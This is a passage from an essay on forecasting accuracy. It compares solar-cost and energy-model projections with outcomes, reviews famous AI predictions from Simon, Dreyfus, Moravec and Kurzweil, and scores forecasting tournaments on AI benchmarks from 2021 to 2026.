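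Some of the problem was old data. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models in the IPCC's database. About 85% of the scenarios had higher solar costs for 2040 than the middle of their forecast, and several had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has today. Many started from a current price that was too high. Once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting prices, most scenarios agreed with their forecast.

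Other recent projections have had similar trouble. In *Clean technology cost projections*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) compiled cost data from 114 studies and say many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar and batteries. pv magazine, a solar trade publication, reports on a comparison of 150 scenarios from 40 studies. A few tracked the fall in the price of large solar plants from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the plunge that followed.

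### The modellers' reply

Modellers reply that they never meant their scenarios as predictions. In a Q&A about its *World Energy Outlook 2020*, the IEA asks which of its scenarios is a forecast and answers, "None of them." Each scenario shows what would follow from a given set of policies. The IEA grants that solar grew much faster than in its earlier scenarios, and says this happened because governments later adopted stronger policies. China, for example, greatly raised its solar targets after 2007.

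This is a reasonable defence of the growth figures, since a scenario built on the policies of 2006 should not include the policies of 2008. It works less well for costs. Way and colleagues plotted past projections of the cost of solar electricity, using only runs with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technological progress, and the projected costs were still far above the actual ones. If a scenario's policies are at least as strong as the real ones, a projected cost that is much too high is an error in the model.

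Writing in *Hits and Misses*, the political scientist Roger Pielke (2025) adds that scenarios have to be plausible to be useful. Governments also use them to plan, whatever the modellers call them. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) treated projections as scenario-dependent forecasts in an earlier version of their paper, and called the consequences of such consistent errors "alarming". In the published version, which is milder, they accept that the word "projection" signals that the numbers are not meant as forecasts.

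A modeller can nearly always say that a projection's conditions were not met, as with the conditional forecasts that Cochrane wanted from hedgehogs. But there are many model projections with written assumptions, so we can pick out the ones whose assumptions came closest to what happened.

The models did better on quantities that change slowly. A study of the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Way and colleagues say the models are also better on established technologies such as fossil fuels.

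### Trends that stopped

Coal power shows how a simple trend can fail. The cost of building coal plants in the United States fell for nearly seventy years, until about 1970, and then rose for two decades, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). A forecaster who extended the trend in 1970 would have been wrong even about its direction. Solar's trend covered far fewer years in 2010, as do trend lines for AI abilities now.

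Coal power also had a natural cost floor. Way and colleagues note that as plants improved, the cost of their electricity came to depend mostly on the price of fuel, which has had no long-run trend in 140 years. Solar panels need no fuel, so there was less reason to expect a floor for them. Someone who knew how the two technologies worked could have seen this difference, but a price chart alone would not have shown it.

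Baumgärtner and Farmer use this kind of reasoning to argue that the cost of wind power will soon depart from its trend. They split the cost into parts and forecast each one separately. Turbines have been getting about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen in almost three decades. A likely reason is that turbines got cheaper partly by getting bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to put up. These other costs will make up a growing share of the total, so they expect wind to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off at about $35. Extending the past trend in total cost would give a much lower figure.

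Their floor comes from measured costs, unlike the solar floors in the older models, and it held up when they removed recent years from the data and forecast them. But it may already be too high. IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs 2025* puts the average for new onshore wind farms at $33 in 2025. The two figures measure different things, because IRENA's average is weighted towards China, which built about three-quarters of the new wind capacity. Chinese turbines cost about a third as much as Western ones. It will take decades to find out whether the wind forecast is right.

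IRENA also reports that the cost of solar electricity did not fall in 2025. One flat year is weak evidence that the trend has ended. In Farmer and Lafond's data, module prices fell by about 10% in an average year, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so roughly one year in four should show no fall.

### Does the simpler method usually win?

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 97 comparisons in 32 papers. The balance of evidence did not favour complex methods in any of the papers, and complexity increased forecast error by 27% on average in the 25 papers that gave numbers. Green and Armstrong counted a method as simple if the people using the forecast could easily understand it. That definition leaves room for judgment about which methods qualify, and both had long argued for simple ones.

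The M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, are a more neutral test because the organisers score everyone on data they held back. The first, published in 1982, used 1,001 series of mostly business and economic figures. Statistically sophisticated methods did no better overall than simple ones such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives the most weight to recent ones. In the third, published in 2000, the best method turned out to be almost the same as exponential smoothing with a trend added.

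The pattern then changed. The fourth competition, in 2018, used 100,000 time series, and the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. It was about 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, a plain average of three smoothing methods. Entries that used only machine learning did worse than the benchmark. In the fifth competition, in 2020, entrants forecast daily sales at Walmart. Machine learning methods took the top places, and the winner beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20%, but more than nine in ten of the roughly 5,500 teams failed to beat that benchmark.

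Complex methods can forecast better than simple ones when there is enough data to train them and a fair way to test them. The machine-learning systems at Walmart learned from tens of thousands of related sales records. Solar cost forecasters have a single price history that gains one number a year, which is too little to settle the many assumptions in a large energy model. Farmer and Lafond partly got around this by pooling data from 53 technologies. They used the extra data to estimate the likely size of their errors and kept the forecasting rule simple.

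## Predictions about artificial intelligence from the 1950s to the 2010s

People who predicted artificial intelligence (AI) in the twentieth century could not extend a series of past measurements, as forecasters of solar panel prices can, because researchers had not agreed on how to measure a machine's intelligence. They argued instead from programs they had just written, from philosophy, or from the speed and price of computers, which they could measure. Several of their predictions became famous, and the oldest have had nearly seventy years to come true.

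### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, with whom he had built some of the first AI programs, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

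Simon and Newell based their predictions on working programs. Their Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic work of logic, using heuristics, or rules of thumb that narrow a search. Until then computers had mostly handled well-structured problems, and they expected heuristics to extend computers to problems that people solve by judgment. A year later they wrote, with J. C. Shaw, that this needed "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. The mathematician Richard Bellman was unimpressed. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, he advised anyone who wanted honour as a prophet to "never make negative predictions".

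None of the four predictions came true on time. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 1960. According to AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions, the best programs of 1968 were well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years late. Under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used for technology forecasts, the win would have had to come by 1970 to count as on time.

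Computers also proved important new theorems, as Simon had predicted, but decades after his deadline. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in geometry, expected machines to be proving interesting results in number theory within three years, but they were not. An admiring reviewer credited his program with a proof that mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. In 1965 Dreyfus thought that the important theorem Simon had predicted was still a long way off.

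Nobody can say when the prediction about music came true, because Simon did not say which critics had to approve. The prediction about psychology is still false, because most psychologists do not write their theories as computer programs. Simon continued to treat programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe.

Simon also predicted that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. People usually quote this from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original texts, found that Simon had said it by 1960. In the same passage, Simon applied the economic principle of comparative advantage, which says that people will specialise in whatever they do relatively well, even if machines can do everything. He expected people to keep rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services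 that need face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant a machine with general human-level intelligence.

Taken literally, the claim was false in 1980 and 1985 and is still false. Machines cannot yet do much of the rough manual work that Simon expected people to keep.

### Dreyfus's case against AI

Dreyfus's paper, which RAND published in December 1965, is about ninety pages, much longer than Simon's talk. It opens by describing how researchers in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had early success and then stalled. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had no system that translated well.

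Dreyfus then tried to explain why. People stay vaguely aware of a whole situation while they attend to one part of it. They can tell what matters and can leave a meaning ambiguous until they need to settle it. Dreyfus argued that a digital computer can do none of this, because it works only with separate, unambiguous items.

His chess example illustrates the argument. To evaluate a position, a program needs a definition of "danger". Whether an attacked piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether the capture would expose the other king to check, and who is ahead in the game. A better definition has to take in more of the board, and eventually factors such as the threat of a forced mate, which themselves depend on which pieces are in danger. The programmer can break this circle with a crude definition, but then the program plays badly. Otherwise the program loops and cannot play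 at all. A human player makes "danger" only as precise as the next move requires.

From this Dreyfus derived a forecast for each kind of intelligent activity.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Forecast for digital computers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association and simple formal systems | Word-by-word translation, noughts and crosses, draughts | Programmable | Correct |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, hard mathematical proofs | Possible only to a small extent | Computers beat the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and they have found proofs of important theorems |
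| Informal activity | Riddles, translation that respects context, recognising distorted patterns | Impossible | Computers now do all of these, though unevenly |

He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought such machines would eventually have to be non-digital.

Dreyfus was right about the pace of progress in his day. By the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard the problem was, according to Muehlhauser, and governments had cut funding. But computers have since passed the limits he predicted. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh note in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that computers could by then translate most passages well enough to be understood, and that one had beaten human champions at *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz full of ambiguous clues.

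Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized the weak step in Dreyfus's argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer a thousand or a million times larger could do. He also said that whenever one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem was unsolvable. Papert reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while the paper was in press. Papert's claim that there was "no stagnation" did not hold up well in the 1970s.

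Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by pointing out that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of the time. On that reading Dreyfus was nearly right, because today's systems are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted these two traditions in a later essay. But Hubert's hope for non-digital machines is hard to reconcile with this defence, since neural networks run on digital computers.

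The simplest part of Dreyfus's argument, that early success in AI had repeatedly led to a stall, supported the forecast that came true. His philosophical analysis explained well why the programs of 1965 failed, but it also led him to claim, wrongly, that no digital computer could ever do better.

Readers in 1965 would have had trouble seeing that Dreyfus was the better forecaster. Armstrong and colleagues compare him with the four scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, where AI got its name. The four were leading experts, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They broke the problem into parts, acknowledged difficulties, and suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on getting machines to use language, form abstractions or improve themselves. Dreyfus was an outsider with an insulting tone. Armstrong and colleagues conclude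 that the proposal deserved more trust by any reasonable standard of the time but turned out far less accurate.

### Judging a prediction by its type of argument

Armstrong and colleagues wanted a way to assess AI predictions before the outcome is known. They first ask what a prediction claims. It may give a date for some milestone, describe what will follow if a condition is met, say that a certain plan will work, or make a general point about AI, such as that some approach must fail. Then they ask what supports it, and distinguish six kinds of support:

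- a causal model, which derives the outcome from known causes
- a non-causal model, such as a trend extended into the future
- the outside view
- a philosophical argument
- expert judgment
- non-expert judgment

Most predictions combine several of these, and an assessor can check each one separately. Expert judgment on dates for AI deserves little trust, because experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody gets feedback on a machine that doesn't exist yet. To test a trend, Armstrong and colleagues propose asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They also ask whether a goal needs "grind" (a predictable amount of work) or "insight" (a new idea). Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, and they saw no good way to predict when that would happen.

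The forecasts of the roboticist Hans Moravec show how the scheme works. In the 1990s he predicted that computers with the power of a human brain would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. His calculation, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, starts from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
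2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec then extended the falling price of computing until a cheap machine could do that much.

Moravec's claim is a date, based on a price curve, which is a non-causal model. The curve was the most reliable part of his forecast. Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies forecasts about AI, found that computing then cost about three times what the curve implied, a small error given that prices had fallen by many powers of ten. The hardware he predicted arrived on schedule. The GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that Nvidia launched at $1,999 in 2025, does roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second.

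The estimate of the brain's power is less reliable because it scales up from one small piece of tissue. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the 1970s he put the figure at about one trillion operations a second, a hundredth of his later estimate. He had found that the cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade, so the revision alone delayed the forecast by about ten years.

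Moravec relied on expert judgment for the last step, from enough computing power to an intelligent machine. He begins his chapter by asserting that the growth of computing power determines the pace of progress in AI. In the scheme's terms, he treated AI as grind, and Armstrong and colleagues note that people who predict AI from hardware trends often assume, without arguing for it, that no new insight is needed. Machines did become capable of a great deal of intellectual work in the 2020s, as his date implied, but a cheap computer with the power of a brain was not enough to produce them. Companies trained these systems in data centres, on thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Moravec's calculation covered the computing needed to run a mind but left out what was needed to produce one.

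### Kurzweil's dated forecasts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also argued from the growth of computing, and he published far more dates. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil supported them with a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which he meant to explain the pace of biological evolution, technology and computing together.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the law by imagining different histories. A meteor could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, or the ancient Greeks could have begun an industrial revolution, so a law that fixes the timing of such events is almost certainly wrong. The narrower claim that computers will keep improving exponentially passes the same test, because it is hard to think of a small change in recent history that would have stopped this improvement.

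They then split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments in total. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011.

| Grader | Result |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own reviews | 102 of 108 correct (94%), and in another count 127 of 147 (86%) |
| Nine recruited volunteers | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false, 11% impossible to classify |
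| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 57% false or weakly false |

The 78% figure given earlier is also Kurzweil's own. The Youtopia exercise was less careful, because the statements were not in random order. But no outside grade is close to Kurzweil's, and he conceded little, saying that even the predictions he counted as wrong "were not all wrong".

Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific. One was that people would be harvesting unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Armstrong and colleagues admit that they have no objective measure of how hard such things were to foresee in 1999. They also conclude that Kurzweil's model deserves more attention than his judgment, since he grades himself so generously that he is probably learning little from his errors. The useful part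 of the model was a trend that many people knew about, and his grand law added nothing to the model's accuracy.

Kurzweil's best-known forecasts are not yet settled. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means conversing so well that judges take it for a person, and he expects AI to bring about a "singularity" in about 2045.

### The database of AI timelines

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions published since 1950. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled "non-expert". Fifteen predictions had already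 failed, and they followed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts could date AI no better than anyone else.

They also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column the two had used recorded how each prediction was made. The 62 "expert" entries were those that relied on expert authority without further argument. The other 33 included predictions by experts who had given a model or an argument. Moravec, Kurzweil and the statistician I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

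One accidental comparison roughly separated predictions that gave reasons from predictions that did not, and the dates in the two groups were much the same. Grace warns against making much of this, because the groups also mixed experts with other people. She suspects that whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion is largely chance. Kurzweil, for example, gives nearly the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the comparison could not show which group was more accurate.

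AI Impacts then cleaned the data, such as by removing duplicates and survey results, which left 65 predictions. It sorted the predictors by occupation. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the following median for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Middle date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2030 |
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

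The groups differ, though each has only 6 to 16 people. AI Impacts suspects that the differences come from selection, because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it, and people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. Dates from surveys, which also reach people who would not have made a public prediction, were about a decade later than those in public statements from similar people.

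### Which predictions people remember

The database is a skewed sample of what people thought. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Famous quotations are even more skewed, because writers repeat the ones that make the best story.

A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said it would take more than 50. The largest group therefore expected this after 2022, although the quotations that survive from those years suggest that the whole field expected AI within a decade or two.

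Some of those quotations may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it. The article also exaggerated what a robot at Stanford could do and called Alan Turing "Ronald". By the late 1970s John McCarthy, another founder, was telling reporters that human-level AI might take from five to 500 years.

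Fame has also affected which critics people remember. Four years before Dreyfus, the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book that argued against machine intelligence from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems. Taube never explained why the same theorem would not rule out intelligence in human brains. Muehlhauser stopped reading the book after four chapters. Dreyfus's arguments held up best among the philosophical critics of AI, so judging the whole group by him makes it look better than it was.

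## Short AI forecasts with resolved outcomes, 2021 to 2026

Few twentieth-century AI predictions came with a probability or a test that could settle them. By 2021 researchers had many such tests, called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems on which anyone can score an AI system. A forecaster can estimate the probability that the best score will pass 50% by a certain day, and anyone can then check the result. Several groups have since collected forecasts of this kind, often with a few sentences of reasons.

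### The 2021 forecasts for competition mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, to collect forecasts on four AI benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people estimated the best score any AI system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a full range of possible scores, so Steinhardt could check whether the outcome fell inside the interval they considered 90% likely.

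| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust version (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the 90% interval. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected about 52% by 2025. AI systems reached 50% three years sooner. Steinhardt had found even the 52% forecast surprisingly high, and at least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the test was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

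The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some of the ranges could be. But the error persisted in a separate, more careful forecast, for which Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Its members worked without that limit. They were forecasting the score for 2026, and 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of their range.

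Some of the miss was bad luck with the date. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. Timing doesn't explain the error in the longer forecasts, though. The same forecasters expected 21% by June 2023, and the score by then was 69.6%.

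MATH's history gave forecasters little to extrapolate. Its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger, and had written that large gains would need better methods. Google used better methods for Minerva, training it further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text and having it work through each problem step by step many times and take the most common answer. Other benchmarks would have been a more useful comparison. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. Forecasters who knew of such cases could not have predicted Minerva's 50.3%, but they would have had a reason to make their ranges much wider.

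### Checking the reasons as well as the numbers

In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023 and his reasoning for them. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he graded both the forecasts and the reasoning.

For MATH, Steinhardt looked at the overall trend and listed ways systems might improve, such as bigger models, more training on mathematical text and better step-by-step reasoning. He also guessed how much each would add. The actual score fell at the 41st percentile of his range, and the MMLU score at the 66th. Most of the improvements he listed had happened, plausibly by about the amounts he expected. But he had forgotten that companies train bigger models on more data, and he hadn't considered that a new record-holder might do less of something than the old one. The 2023 record-holder, a version of GPT-4, received extra training on only 1.5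 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. Steinhardt called the reasoning good but not great, and noted that two questions are a small sample.

Steinhardt's knowledge of AI systems let him catch one error in advance. In 2022 he pointed out that Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU, 72.5%, was too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. The outcome was far outside Hypermind's range. However, the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well as Steinhardt and perhaps slightly better.

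### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, wanted to know whether written argument could bring people with opposing views closer to agreement. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The experts worked on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Together, the participants answered 59 questions, many for several dates, on topics ranging from benchmark scores to human extinction by 2100.

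*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. Participants wrote rationales throughout, and the call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said these should persuade others to change their views.

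The organisers paid for accuracy on the questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. Forecasts for 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes, so on the long-run questions they rewarded people who correctly predicted other participants' answers, and offered bonuses to those who also wrote persuasive rationales.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although participants were offered money for persuading others.

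Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully updating on each new argument. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no outcome would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this explanation, people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

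Participants who commented on the announcement offered more ordinary explanations. They said that replies often took more than a week, and one had forgotten the question by then. Many notes were hasty, teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, and there were too many questions to debate any of them thoroughly. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The groups also differed from the start. Some 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore shows that four months of typed comments persuaded hardly anyone, but it doesn't show that good arguments can't.

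### Scoring 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 (of 172, counting each date separately). The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

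The AI questions went differently. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the outcome that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
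| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but were still badly wrong. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

Unexpectedly fast progress in language models lay behind all four AI results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives 1 in 32,000, which overstates how unlikely the results were together. Had language models stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would have looked right on all four questions.

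Participants made the opposite error on the climate questions. They expected clean technology to advance much faster than it did, and the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

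On both AI and climate technology, the experts predicted more change than the superforecasters. They were right about AI but wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Different experts made the two sets of forecasts, so no single person's temperament explains the pattern. People who work on a technology may tend to expect it to move quickly, just as Tetlock's political specialists overpredicted change in their own regions. If so, the AI experts' advantage came partly from working in a field that happened to speed up.

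Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

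The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose view of the long term to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The scores therefore support neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

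### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, scored their forecasts in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect rapid change.

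| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

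OpenAI's new o3 model had just raised some of the starting scores, so people who knew about it could already see part of the progress on SWE-Bench and FrontierMath.

A few dozen people also wrote down their reasons. On Cybench, many wrote that the test looked hard, or that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, rather than extending the trend in past scores. On RE-Bench, people with middling forecasts came closest, and they tended to rely on past rates of improvement. Some of the highest forecasts exceeded 1.82, the maximum possible score implied by the survey's information.

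Respondents forecasting SWE-Bench scores argued that the benchmark's tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies were working hard to score well on it, and that scores climb quickly once a benchmark is half solved. Epoch AI considers all three arguments sound, but the forecast was seven points too high, and Epoch AI isn't sure why.

The largest miss was on revenue. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Some of the gap came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but many respondents had also assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. It grew nearly fivefold from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, and tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important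 problem, and about 0.6% did. A few imagined a wave of public alarm over jobs and safety and gave figures above 5%.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but were no more accurate.

### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1.7 million words of participants' rationales. Most of the survey's questions won't resolve for years, but a few have already resolved.

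In late 2025, panel members forecast the best score on the hardest programming problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss looks smaller in raw counts because, as a commenter noted, this part of the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved one each and three between them.

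Panel members often gave the same number for different reasons. Experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts of how many data centres companies would build and how much those companies would be worth, but some attributed the boom to a bubble and others to AI agents that would increase revenue without adding staff. An accurate forecast from such a panel would not show which explanation was right.

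Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed eighteen months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as most of what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen.

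| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

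(Todd's 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the institute's 33%, and he doesn't explain the difference. Both are well above what the panel expected.)

The panel did worse on FrontierMath than the AI Digest respondents, who several months earlier had correctly expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Few forecasts predicted faster progress than actually occurred. One that did was the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as their scenario had described, a figure later raised to 75%.

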